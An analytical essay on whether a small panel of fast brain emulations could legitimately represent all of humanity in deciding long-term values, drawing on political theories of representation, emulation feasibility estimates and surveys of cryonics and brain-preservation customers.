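# Whether a Few Emulated Deliberators Can Represent All of Humanity

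## Emulated deliberators and the claim to speak for everyone

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but writers have discussed possible uses for the technology for more than thirty years. One such use is deliberation about what humanity ought to value and aim for in the long run. A few people would have their brains scanned, and their emulations, running much faster than biological brains, would work out the answer. Everyone else would receive the result of centuries of thought, perhaps within a year.

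Whether such a group could act for the billions of people outside it depends less on neuroscience than on political theory, survey statistics and psychology, where people have long studied how a few can represent many.

### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. This difference matters a good deal for a deliberating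 panel, because its members would spend nearly all their time on questions that their originals (the biological people who were scanned) never wrote about.

To build an emulation, researchers would record living neurons to learn how they respond to their inputs. They would also map the wiring, which today means fixing a dead brain chemically, cutting it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, imaging each slice under an electron microscope and tracing every neuron through the stack. Then they would write the cells and connections into a program and tune it until its activity matched the recordings. Nobody would have to understand how the whole brain reasons. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the old language can do without knowing how the program works.

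As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it and what electrical properties each cell has. The program needs these too. Deliberation adds a harder requirement, because a mind that deliberates has to change. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, a model with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. If the modellers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the result, on the memo's guess, would be a recognisable person with altered learning, emotions and personality, much as after long use of a drug. Such an emulation might pass for its original on the first day and then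 drift for reasons unrelated to argument.

Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that a model works internally like the original. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring map to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly, but the researchers learned nothing about worms or flies from it. Similarly, talking like the original would not be enough to show that an emulated panel member thinks like the original.

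Progress so far has come in worms, larval fish and fruit flies. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. No synapse-level map of the human brain exists, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Models at human scale are mostly tests of whether a supercomputer can run them.

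Scanning a brain by slicing it destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two alternatives, replacing neurons one at a time and scanning the brain without harming it, though no technology for the harmless scan is in sight. After a harmless scan there would be two beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave, and philosophers disagree about whether DigiDave is Dave. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious but is unsure whether it would be the same person. An emulation could represent people even if most of these questions stay open, because it could judge as its original would without strictly being the same person. Identity still matters if people chose Dave to speak for them, since DigiDave may not have inherited that appointment.

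### Copies and subjective time

An emulation is a program with a stored state, so whoever holds it can duplicate it. Hanson describes copying one emulation's state onto new hardware while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, but diverge as their experiences differ. All the emulations that descend from one original make up a lineage. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines people using temporary copies to study and discuss a philosophical question in depth. The copies would then bring a summary back to the person who made them, who could see how differences in expertise and experience had led the copies to different opinions.

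Because an emulation is software, it can also run as fast as its hardware allows, whereas chemistry limits the speed of biological neurons. Karnofsky mentions speed-ups of perhaps thousands or millions of times. At 1,000 times biological speed, an hour outside would be about six weeks of subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, and a day would be two years and nine months. A panel that waited a day for an answer from someone outside would therefore experience a wait of nearly three years. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. Nobody knows whether this would happen, because no emulation exists.

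### The long reflection and a panel of 200

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord brought the term into use. Karnofsky gives two examples of the haste it is meant to prevent: spreading through the galaxy too quickly, and fixing a society's institutions in place before its members have the wisdom to choose them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists carrying out this reflection among the roles emulations might have in the longer-term future, along with providing a "ground-truth" for human values, but doesn't elaborate on either.

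Emulated deliberators are attractive partly because they could think quickly. If people reflected for a thousand years at the biological pace, some forty generations would have to hold off from irreversible steps, and any group that refused to wait could pre-empt the result. A fast panel might finish within a year. Its members would also have human minds. A machine designed from scratch might have aims that no human shares, and its designers would need a way to give it human values, whereas an emulation inherits its original's values along with everything else in the scan. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes the research but grants that an emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", meaning a machine with general human abilities and broadly human aims. It objects that an uploaded person would be both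 very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

That combination would worry people less if they could undo the panel's work, but they might not be able to. Karnofsky points out that emulated people need not age or die, and that whoever sets up their virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever some protected feature, such as who holds power, was about to change. This could entrench a dictator or guarantee basic rights for a very long time. Voters can remove a legislature that misjudges them, but they might never get to vote on a panel whose conclusions went into the founding rules of such a stable civilisation. People born long afterwards would then live under a decision that 200 minds made in a single calendar year.

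Suppose the panel consists of 200 emulations, each of a different person, running at 1,000 times biological speed. In one calendar year, each member would have 1,000 subjective years to think, for a total of 200,000 person-years. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, each member would stand for about 41 million living people, roughly the population of Canada. A member of the lower house of India's parliament, which has 543 seats, stands for fewer than three million. The panel could not close this gap by listening to everyone. A member would need 78 calendar years without a break to spend one minute with each of 41 million people, and faster hardware would not shorten that time because living people would still talk at normal speed. Copies of the member could share the work, but then someone would have to decide how copies count.

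The panel is small because emulations would be expensive, at least at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a single human brain in one year would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Running one emulation at ordinary speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent. The memo puts the world stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at about 40 million, enough for about 2,000 emulations. These figures are rough, were worked out with the help of an AI model, and assume no speed-up. Based on the memo's estimate of the arithmetic involved, running 200 emulations at 1,000 times biological speed would need between one and three billion such chips. The speed in the example is therefore an assumption, well beyond what present hardware could supply.

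### The claim in six premises

The claim is that such a panel could settle humanity's long-term values on behalf of everyone, including the billions of people outside it. The argument below is a reconstruction, and none of the writers named above puts it in this form.

1. Likeness or good judgement gives a person standing to decide for others. A panel member may speak for 41 million people because the member resembles them in the ways that matter, or because the member judges well about their good. The 41 million need not have chosen the member. Political theorists treat likeness and judgement as different kinds of representation, and people who have argued over whom to upload first have already divided along that line.

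2. The people whom the organisers scan can form a fair sample. Some method of choosing, applied to those who are able and willing to undergo the scan, would yield a panel whose mix of backgrounds and moral outlooks is close enough to humanity's own.

3. A few hundred are enough. Two hundred minds can hold the range of outlooks that bears on the decision, including those of small peoples and of people with rare convictions, and a panel of 2,000 or 20,000 would not come to a materially different conclusion.

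4. The group still stands for the public after long deliberation. By the end of the calendar year the members may hold views that no living person holds. The premise is that they still speak for the living, for instance because the living would have reached the same views had they had the same thousand years.

5. Copying does not distort the count. One member might run as a single program and another as ten thousand, all of them arguing and perhaps all of them voting. The outcome would still give the people behind each member their proper weight.

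6. The panel also covers people whom nobody can scan. These include young children, the dead, people not yet born, and those whom illness, distance or refusal keeps away from the scanner. Either somebody on the panel can stand in for them, or some rule protects their interests.

How strong these premises must be depends on why a defender thinks the panel has authority. A defender who appeals only to the members' good judgement doesn't need a fair sample, and may prefer twenty wise members to two hundred ordinary ones. If the panel's authority instead comes from its likeness to humanity, it needs both a fair sample and enough members, and its defenders must also explain why a likeness that held on the day of the scan should last through a thousand years of argument. Both kinds of defender must explain how copies count and who speaks for the people the scanner cannot reach.

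## What it means to represent someone: likeness, trusteeship and surrogacy

In ordinary English, to "represent" people can mean to resemble them or to judge well on their behalf. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these meanings in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and most later writers start from her classification. On her broadest definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, to represent people is to "make present again" those who are absent.

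Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. The formalistic view concerns the institutions through which representatives gain their position (authorisation) and the people they represent can hold them responsible for their actions (accountability). On the descriptive view, a representative stands for people by resembling them, as a sample stands for a population. On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people through what he or she means to them, as a monarch may. On the substantive view, a representative acts for people by serving their interests.

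A panel could succeed on one of these views and fail on the rest. If 200 members matched humanity in age, faith and income but spent 1,000 years playing chess, they would represent humanity by likeness but do nothing on its behalf. A committee of conscientious philosophers from one university might act on humanity's behalf while resembling very few people. Neither group would be authorised to represent humanity unless someone entitled to authorise it had done so.

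### Trustees and the people who appoint them

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to the House of Commons that he would not take instructions from them. Political theorists would now say he was refusing to be a delegate, who follows constituents' expressed wishes, and offering to be a trustee, who follows his own judgement of their good. Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. But he held that it was a matter of reason, and he saw no sense in reaching the conclusion before the discussion. He objected to having "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", with the deciders perhaps 300 miles from the arguments.

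Members of an emulated panel would have to be trustees. Few people have formed a view, let alone issued instructions, on what humanity should do over the next million years, and a member who sent a question outside might wait subjective years for the answer. Burke's argument for trusteeship suits the panel in one respect, since its members would hear far more argument than anyone else. But his argument also rests on the premise that Parliament serves one nation with one interest. Pitkin reads him as treating that interest as objective and independent of what any particular person wants, so good judges could find it whoever they were. The panel would have to work out, among other things, whether humanity has a single long-term interest of this kind, so a defender who borrows Burke's premise assumes part of the answer beforehand.

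Burke also had an electorate in Bristol, which chose him and could drop him at the next election. According to the editorial note to one edition of his speech, he had previously sat for Wendover, from 1765, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did as Verney wished. He lost that seat when Verney ran short of money. An emulated trustee would be closer to Burke at Wendover, because whoever paid for the scans and owned the hardware would decide who joined the panel and could switch a member off, whatever the public thought.

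The panel's members could be authorised without being individually elected. States could appoint them by treaty, although many governments have no electoral mandate to pass on. A worldwide referendum could approve a method of selection before anyone was scanned. Selection by lot has a precedent in ancient Athens, which Daniela Cammack describes in a 2022 symposium introduced by Jane Mansbridge. Athenians drew 500 councillors by lot from volunteers and regarded them as acting on behalf of the whole city. However, the councillors served for a year, and the citizens' assembly remained supreme over them. Cammack adds that we can presume people who stay away from a decision are content to leave it to others only if everyone who wanted to take part could have done so. With 200 seats for 8.2 billion people, the panel would not meet that condition.

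### What likeness is supposed to deliver

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, defines descriptive representatives as people whose own persons and lives are in some sense typical of those they represent. Shared experience counts as well as visible traits, so a legislator who grew up farming is to that degree a descriptive representative of farmers. Most theorists had dismissed the idea, arguing that we can't infer from resemblance what a representative will do. Mansbridge agrees that the main test is whether representatives serve people's interests, but argues that likeness helps them do so under certain conditions.

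One such condition is mistrust between groups with a history of domination. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also Black. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women, she found no difference, so likeness doesn't encourage communication in every group. It would do little to help the panel communicate with people outside it anyway, because members would have almost no time to talk with them.

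Mansbridge's condition of uncrystallised interests matters more here. Interests are uncrystallised when an issue is so new that parties and candidates have taken no position on it. In 1993, for example, Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag through an amendment to a bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat the amendment. She had almost certainly never mentioned the patent in a campaign, but her constituents could have predicted her reaction from the life she had led. A representative's life may be the best evidence voters have of how she will act on an unforeseen question.

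Nearly every question before the panel would be of this kind. Likeness would therefore be most useful at the start, when members' reactions still came from lives like those of the people outside. If a member's original was 40 when scanned, those 40 years would make up less than four per cent of the member's experience by the end of the calendar year. By then, there would be much less basis for the kind of prediction that worked for Moseley-Braun.

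Mansbridge's two remaining conditions apply where a group has been shut out of power. Seeing its members govern can change beliefs about the group's ability to rule and make the group more attached to the political system. An emulated panel might bring some of this benefit to peoples long governed by others, even if their members on the panel argued no differently from anyone else.

How many members a group needs depends on what the panel is doing. Deliberation, in principle, requires only one person to present each relevant perspective. When interests conflict and the panel has to vote, each interest needs votes in proportion to the number of people who share it. Mansbridge thinks that even deliberation usually calls for several members from a group, because they can develop ideas together, voice unpopular views more easily, spread across committees, and show the disagreements within their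 group. On the panel of 200, a people the size of Canada's would get one member and so would have none of these advantages.

The political theorist Anne Phillips, in *The Politics of Presence* (1995), put more weight on who the representatives are. According to Saward's *The representative claim* (2006), Phillips and Iris Young challenged the dominance of "ideas" over "presence" in theories of representation. If only ideas mattered, any sincere advocate of a group's opinions could represent it. Mansbridge reports two of Phillips's reasons for rejecting this. Parties offer ideas in packages, and some concerns are never included in any of them. People who have lived with an exclusion are also better placed to open up policy options that nobody has yet proposed. On this view, organisers who failed to recruit from a particular people could not make up for it by giving the panel a thorough file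 of that people's opinions, because the file would contain only answers to questions that had already been asked.

Choosing representatives by likeness also has a drawback, which Mansbridge calls essentialism. Insisting that only women can represent women suggests that all women share some essence, and that women cannot represent men. She would reduce this problem by choosing groups for historical reasons, such as past exclusion from the vote, and by including enough members to show the differences within each group. A panel of 200 could follow the first recommendation much more easily than the second.

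### Gyroscopes and surrogates

Voters usually expect candidates to make promises and keep them. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this promissory representation and describes other forms that don't depend on promises, two of which are closely relevant to the panel.

A gyroscopic representative looks inward and acts on principles and common sense that come partly from his or her own background. In 1981 a rural Illinois legislator told Mansbridge that he knew how his constituents felt about a proposed constitutional amendment because their upbringing and work had been like his. Voters control such a representative only by choosing well at the start. Mansbridge accepts that the relationship can be democratic even if voters and their representative never communicate after the selection, as long as communication during it is open and accurate and helps voters understand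 their own interests.

An emulated panel member would be about as gyroscopic, or guided by its own principles, as a representative can be. Mansbridge's account is probably the best existing defence of such representatives, but it depends on people choosing their own representative. If organisers or a lottery picked the members, the 41 million people behind each one would never have had the single moment of control that justifies letting a gyroscopic representative act without further control.

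Surrogate representatives act for people outside their own districts. Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, heard from Black citizens far outside the state, and his district administrator said that people treated him as the congressman for the entire Southwest. Voters in his own district could elect or remove him, but these other citizens could not. Every panel member would be a surrogate with no home district, and so would have no voters who could remove them.

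Burke's virtual representation resembles Mansbridge's surrogate representation, but it concerned fixed, objective interests and the good of the nation as a whole. Mansbridge's version also covers changing preferences and bargaining between groups whose interests conflict, so it matters that each group is represented in proportion. She argues that none of the newer forms of representation meets the ordinary test of accountability, and the standards she proposes apply to the whole system rather than to each pairing of representative and constituent. A panel might meet such a standard even if no member answered to anyone, so long as each conflicting interest had its due share of seats. The case for surrogacy therefore depends on the panel being a fair sample.

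### Holding a very fast panel to account

If the panel reported to the public once per calendar year, each member would live 1,000 subjective years between reports. To give members the equivalent of a four-year term, the public would have to vote every 35 hours, or 250 times a year. Voters would also need to know what they were judging, but if every member wrote one page per subjective day, the panel would produce about 73 million pages a year.

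Organisers could partly avoid this by pausing the panel while the public read and replied, so that its members didn't experience the wait. A four-week public review after every four subjective years would still add about 19 years to the project. With a review every 50 subjective years, the whole exercise would take around two and a half years, but members would then go unsupervised for most of a human lifetime.

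Accountability can also come from inside a group or from institutions around it. In the same symposium, the legal scholar Ethan Leib distinguishes the discursive accountability of jurors, who must answer one another's arguments, from the structural accountability that comes from working in a court under a judge. Panel members would have a great deal of discursive accountability. An outside court might provide the structural kind by checking whether they had heard certain evidence or considered certain groups, and sending their conclusions back if they hadn't.

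Leib also recommends oaths, because people chosen by lot don't automatically see themselves as representing anyone. When researchers asked the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate in whose name they spoke, 35 per cent said only their own. Only 22 members said they spoke for the public, while 25 spoke for people like themselves and 24 for a cause. An emulated member who spoke only in their own name would be giving a personal opinion, however carefully considered.

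Emulation would give organisers a sanction that no parliament has, because they could restore a member to its state on the day of the scan and begin again. If they did this whenever they disliked the conclusions, members would be answerable only to the organisers, and the published result would come from whichever run they kept.

### Members who disagree with the people they resemble

A member may resemble a group but reject its views. Mansbridge gives the example of Clarence Thomas, a Black nominee to the US Supreme Court whom the Congressional Black Caucus and the civil rights organisation NAACP opposed. Likeness can be a useful clue to how someone will act, but in Thomas's case people had better evidence. Mansbridge warns that a shared background can lull voters into assuming that a representative serves them, and expects the danger to ease when voters have several such representatives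 to compare. If the panel's only member from a people had abandoned its religion, that member could still explain what the religion was like from within, but the organisers could not count the member's vote as the vote of 41 million believers.

The reverse case is a member who shares a group's views but not its experience. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the progressive senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to write sex equality into the US constitution. He suggested wording modelled on an existing amendment. The women campaigning for the proposal distrusted him, especially after one of his staff reportedly called them hysterical, and they rejected his wording as weaker. Mansbridge believes that unclear wording later helped to defeat the amendment, and that a female senator might have won the campaigners over. That can't be tested, but the episode shows that a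 representative can share people's goal and still be unable to work with them. Panel members returning with unfamiliar proposals could have the same difficulty, since by then none of them would share the bodily life of anyone outside.

The third case could arise only with emulations. Suppose a harmless scan leaves the original alive and, a year later, the original reads the panel's report and disagrees with the emulation. If the emulation is a trustee, the original is one more dissenting constituent, and the disagreement alone proves nothing. The disagreement is much more damaging if the emulation's authority comes from likeness. The original began with the same memories and values and has had only an ordinary year to change. If the emulation no longer speaks for that person, strangers from the same country have even less reason to think it speaks for them.

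The emulation could reply that its original would agree after the same 1,000 years of thought. Outsiders could partly test this by having the emulation explain its reasons to the original at ordinary speed. The original should be unusually receptive, so a failure to persuade them would count against the panel's claim. Success would be harder to interpret, because the emulation would know how to manipulate its listener. The test would be impossible if scanning had destroyed the original's brain.

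Letting the original dismiss the emulation would be a mistake, because the emulation would then answer to one person, whose private opinion would outweigh those of the other 41 million people it was meant to represent.

### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving decisions to mini-publics, groups of randomly selected citizens who are briefed on an issue and then deliberate together, usually for a few days. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, points out that supporters want a mini-public to be both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves its opinions. Before the members deliberate, they may well mirror the public. If deliberation then changes their minds, they no longer hold the public's views, and if it doesn't, an ordinary poll would have been enough. Supporters could argue instead that mini-publics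 make good decisions. But then they have no reason to insist on a mirror, and might do better to choose experts, or to admit foreigners and exclude people likely to be biased.

Lafont also argues that on a contested question, a representative sample contains a majority and a minority who have heard the same evidence, so someone outside the group cannot assume that she would have joined the majority. The members may be "like us" in being ordinary citizens and still not share our values. To use one of Lafont's examples, a person who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust a chamber of commerce that recommends the opposite.

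In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to politically blind deference. A person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect an agent's decisions to match those she would have made herself after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. A citizen who knows nothing about a technical decision does not defer blindly if she has grounds to expect that a party she trusts will decide as she would. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin has no such grounds, so her deference is blind.

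Mansbridge replies that people don't defer blindly to a body if they authorised it and can withdraw that authority. Lafont answers that citizens who handed all decisions to a dictator would not be living in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later. Mansbridge's argument would help the panel even less, since the panel's conclusions might go into rules that nobody could revoke.

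Robert Goodin's reply is harder to dismiss. He imagines a citizen who cares above all that decisions be correct, and who defers to the majority because she believes it is most likely to be right. She seems to be following her own values. Lafont disagrees, because she thinks that accepting a conclusion as one's own means fitting it with one's other beliefs, which requires knowing the reasons for it. Someone told only that editing embryos' genes is permissible doesn't know whether this is because the technique is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, and so can't tell what else she must now believe.

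That shows that Goodin's citizen would not fully understand the decision. It is less clear that the decision would be imposed on her against her values. On long-term questions, many people may want the right answer more than they want their present opinion to win. The panel could claim to act for them, but not for people who believe that their faith has already given them the answer.

Hélène Landemore, whose book *Open Democracy* was the subject of the symposium, and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero both favour lawmaking by people chosen by lot. Advocates argue that the members are like the rest of us and may therefore act as our trustees. Landemore adds that elected parliaments greatly over-represent the wealthy, urban, educated and male, so a lottery should bring laws closer to what the public wants. Lafont can accept this comparison and still object to obeying either body blindly. The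 alternative to the panel might be worse than a parliament if it meant governments and companies settling humanity's future by default. But lottery-chosen legislatures can rotate their members, so that people who have no seat now may have one later, and a new legislature can repeal an old law, neither of which would be possible with a panel that decided once and permanently.

Lee's *Empowered Mini-Publics* (2024) defends mini-publics with binding powers, arguing that their members remain ordinary, accountable and connected to the public. That reasonably describes people who go home after a few weekends, but it would hardly describe members of the panel. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, instead proposes giving voters more control over who enters the lottery. Each voter might nominate five fellow citizens, and those with more nominations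 would be more likely to be drawn, up to a limit. Organisers could use this method to choose whom to scan, which would give people some reason to expect agreement at the start but no control afterwards.

A survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which Lafont discusses, offers some evidence of how far people accept the argument from likeness. Respondents were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as like them, even after allowing for whether they favoured the outcome. They also wanted the assembly to include their opponents and enough members who shared the trait most relevant to the issue. Lafont takes this as a sign that being an ordinary citizen is not enough to earn deference. As she notes, the survey can't settle whether people ought to defer, but it suggests that a panel described only as 200 ordinary humans would not satisfy them.

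### Advising and deciding

Lafont welcomes mini-publics that inform public debate. If a representative group adopts a minority's opinion after hearing the evidence, the minority can use this to challenge the majority, and everyone else has a reason to reconsider the arguments. An emulated panel could play the same role. It would publish its conclusions and reasons, including those of its dissenters, and people outside the panel would decide what to do with them.

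The drawback is that those who receive the advice might ignore it. Christopher Achen, another contributor to the symposium, counts three successful proposals from the Irish assemblies, on same-sex marriage, abortion and blasphemy. He writes that none of the other 50 Irish proposals had become law, nor had any from the assemblies in Iceland and three Canadian provinces. Landemore cites a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81 per cent of the 55 cases with data. These figures aren't directly comparable, because authorities can accept a recommendation without passing a law. Still, they suggest that advice on far more remote matters could easily go unused.

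A public vote on the panel's conclusions would leave the panel to advise and the public to decide. Landemore herself thinks a system that relies on lotteries needs mass referendums to be legitimate. Such a vote would largely answer the complaint that nobody authorised the panel, at least for those able to vote. But it would also bring back the arrangement Burke disliked, in which one group deliberates and another decides. Lafont likewise warns that if voters haven't followed the deliberation, they will decide on their unexamined opinions and the benefit of deliberating will be lost.

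People can still defer blindly to a mini-public when its recommendation is put to a vote. Lafont imagines a recommendation that would have won 65 per cent support but gets 80 per cent because people with no opinion follow the mini-public. Opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public agreement. Such deference is more likely when a panel's reasoning took centuries and few voters could check it. A long public debate, with the panel paused or slowed to answer questions, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

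The panel would also have chosen what people vote on. Voters offered a single plan for the long-term future can approve or reject it, but they can't easily choose one the panel didn't put forward. Organisers could let citizens propose alternatives and require the panel to consider them before the ballot.

An irreversible decision would not be accountable afterwards, however well people had prepared for the vote. Lafont accepts that citizens will often lose, but she wants them to be able to contest the result, for example in court, and reopen the argument later. If a majority approved a plan that nobody could ever change, the minority would permanently lose that power, and so would a majority that came to regret its vote.

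## Who would be scanned first

A panel meant to represent humanity by resembling it must be a fair sample of people, and the case for surrogate representatives also depends on a fair sample. Nobody has yet had the option of a whole-brain scan, so the closest evidence of who would volunteer comes from people who arrange to have their brains preserved at death in the hope of being revived later, in a body or on a computer.

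Most people who arrange to have their brains preserved after death use cryonics, which means storing a dead body or head at very low temperature. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) puts the number of people already in storage at about 400. Another 3,100 living people, or roughly one person in two and a half million, had made legal and financial arrangements to be stored. These people may themselves be among the first to be emulated. If the first scans worked by slicing up dead brains, the best-preserved ones would already be in storage, while organisers would have to find and persuade everybody else.

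The comparison is imperfect, mainly because people who pay for preservation want more life for themselves. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) covers methods from head transplants to uploading, and presents them all as ways to keep a person's own mind going. Panel members would spend a thousand subjective years working on other people's behalf. Some people who would never pay for a second life might accept that as a public duty, and some cryonics customers might decline.

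### Who signs up for cryonics

In 2022 Max Marty surveyed 244 people involved in cryonics. According to the Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*, about 85 per cent were men, the average age was 43, and almost 94 per cent lived in cities or suburbs. Computer science accounted for about 31 per cent of their degrees. Libertarians were the largest political group, also at 31 per cent, followed closely by progressives and social democrats. Very few were conservatives. Only 37 per cent were married, and about a quarter had children. Just over half called themselves atheists. The Society's other figures on religion are inconsistent. It puts religious respondents at a quarter in one place and roughly 20 per cent in another, yet counts nearly 90 per cent as non-religious. It doesn't report incomes or nationalities.

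A panel of 200 with the same sex ratio would include about 170 men and 30 women. Each woman would represent about 137 million women and girls, and each man about 24 million men and boys. More than 100 members would be atheists.

Marty's respondents were not a random sample of cryonics members either. Mathieu Roy, who helps people sign up for cryonics, advertised what appears to be the same survey on LessWrong, copying a Facebook post from its creator. The post also invited people who were interested in cryonics but not ready to join, and only about 55 per cent of respondents had fully signed up. The survey therefore describes people interested in cryonics, whether or not they have signed up, and particularly those who read online forums and answer long questionnaires.

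Many more people are interested in cryopreservation than have signed up for it. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, who work for the European Biostasis Foundation and so have a stake in the subject, recruited 1,478 American internet users through classified advertisements in 36 large cities. The advertisements mentioned "brain freezing" and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card. The respondents were younger and poorer than Americans in general. Of these, 48 per cent agreed that cryopreservation was exciting and that they intended to look into it, and 39 per cent said they would be interested in talking to a company about signing up. Only 6 per cent said they meant to be cryopreserved, and 81 per cent of those had done nothing to formalise the decision, which leaves about 17 people, or one per cent of the sample, who had.

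The group also seems to become more male as commitment rises. In the same survey, being a man had a correlation of 0.125 with answering "not signed up, but interested". Because 20 per cent of respondents gave that answer, this correlation implies that about 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women were interested, so men made up around three-fifths of the interested group. They made up more than four-fifths of Marty's respondents. The two samples differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that women are more likely than men to drop out between being curious and signing a contract.

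### Nectome's customers

Nectome, an American startup, preserves brains chemically and aims to keep the connections between neurons intact. Donnelly (2018) reports that in 2016 its founder's earlier team became the first to preserve all the neurons of a rabbit's brain, and won over $26,000 from the Brain Preservation Foundation for doing so. In 2018 Nectome planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetise them and inject the embalming chemicals while they were still alive. The founders described the process as "100% fatal" (Mukherjee, 2018).

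IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* puts Nectome's waiting list at 25 people and the refundable deposit at $10,000. Altman, one of the first customers, was then president of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Nectome. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, adds that deposits had passed $200,000 although the service was not yet for sale, and that the MIT Media Lab had ended its contract with the company after press coverage of how Nectome promoted its technology. Early the next year, in a story excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*, the founder said the list consisted of 30 "early supporters" and that the company had promised them nothing. The list is too short to support percentages.

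By 2026 Nectome had changed its method and was selling preservations in advance. The company now begins the procedure after death and says it must start within twelve minutes of death, so customers have to travel to Oregon and die there at a planned time under the state's assisted-dying law. In *Nectome*, Harms gives an early price of as little as $20,000 until the end of April. This is a theoretical discount of 92 per cent, which implies a full price of $250,000. The $20,000 bought a discount that grew over ten years until it covered the whole cost. Someone who wanted a guaranteed preservation sooner would pay $100,000.

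The law narrows the group further. Under Oregon's rules, a patient must be at least 18, able to make and communicate medical decisions, and within six months of death from a terminal illness. Since 2023, patients have not had to live in the state. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) counts 400 people who died in 2025 after taking medication under the law. Their median age was 76, against about 31 for the world's population. Half had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent were white, which partly reflects Oregon's population. Only one was Black. But 54 per cent were women, so this route might correct some of the sex imbalance in cryonics.

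In the same figures, 14 per cent of the patients had a neurological disease as their main illness, and another 4.5 per cent had brain cancer. An accurate emulation of a damaged brain would copy the damage. Anyone who died suddenly or whose faith forbids assisted dying would already be missing, and if organisers also turned these patients away, they would get healthier emulations but exclude another group.

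### What people think of uploading

Psychologists have studied attitudes to uploading more directly, mostly by asking people to judge a story. In the story, a scientist takes in tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

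*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. In every study, people who enjoyed science fiction approved of mind uploading more. People who cared strongly about moral purity approved less. In the two studies that measured sexual disgust, people more easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less. These three traits together accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in approval in the last study, which recruited 303 people through Finnish student associations. Religious Americans disapproved more, but among Finns religiosity had no effect once the researchers allowed for moral values.

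The researchers also varied the story, but it made no detectable difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or whether his heart kept beating afterwards. They report that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of the upload. However, they also say that higher scores on their scale mean greater approval of suicide, in which case their result would mean the opposite. The direction of this result matters for any scan that requires a planned death, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

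The finding most worrying for a panel is that approval of mind uploading goes with Machiavellianism, a tendency towards manipulation and calculated self-interest. It comes from *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of 1,007 native English speakers. Writers on AI risk had warned that uploading might attract callous people who would use it to gain power, so the researchers preregistered (committed to in advance) a prediction that psychopathic traits would go with approval. Their first model showed a weak link, which disappeared when they simplified the model. They then tried Machiavellianism and found a sturdier link. The body of the paper makes clear that this analysis was exploratory, although the abstract presents the link as the result of a preregistered model. The raw correlations with approval were 0.18 for Machiavellianism and 0.15 for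 psychopathy, while narcissism was not correlated with approval.

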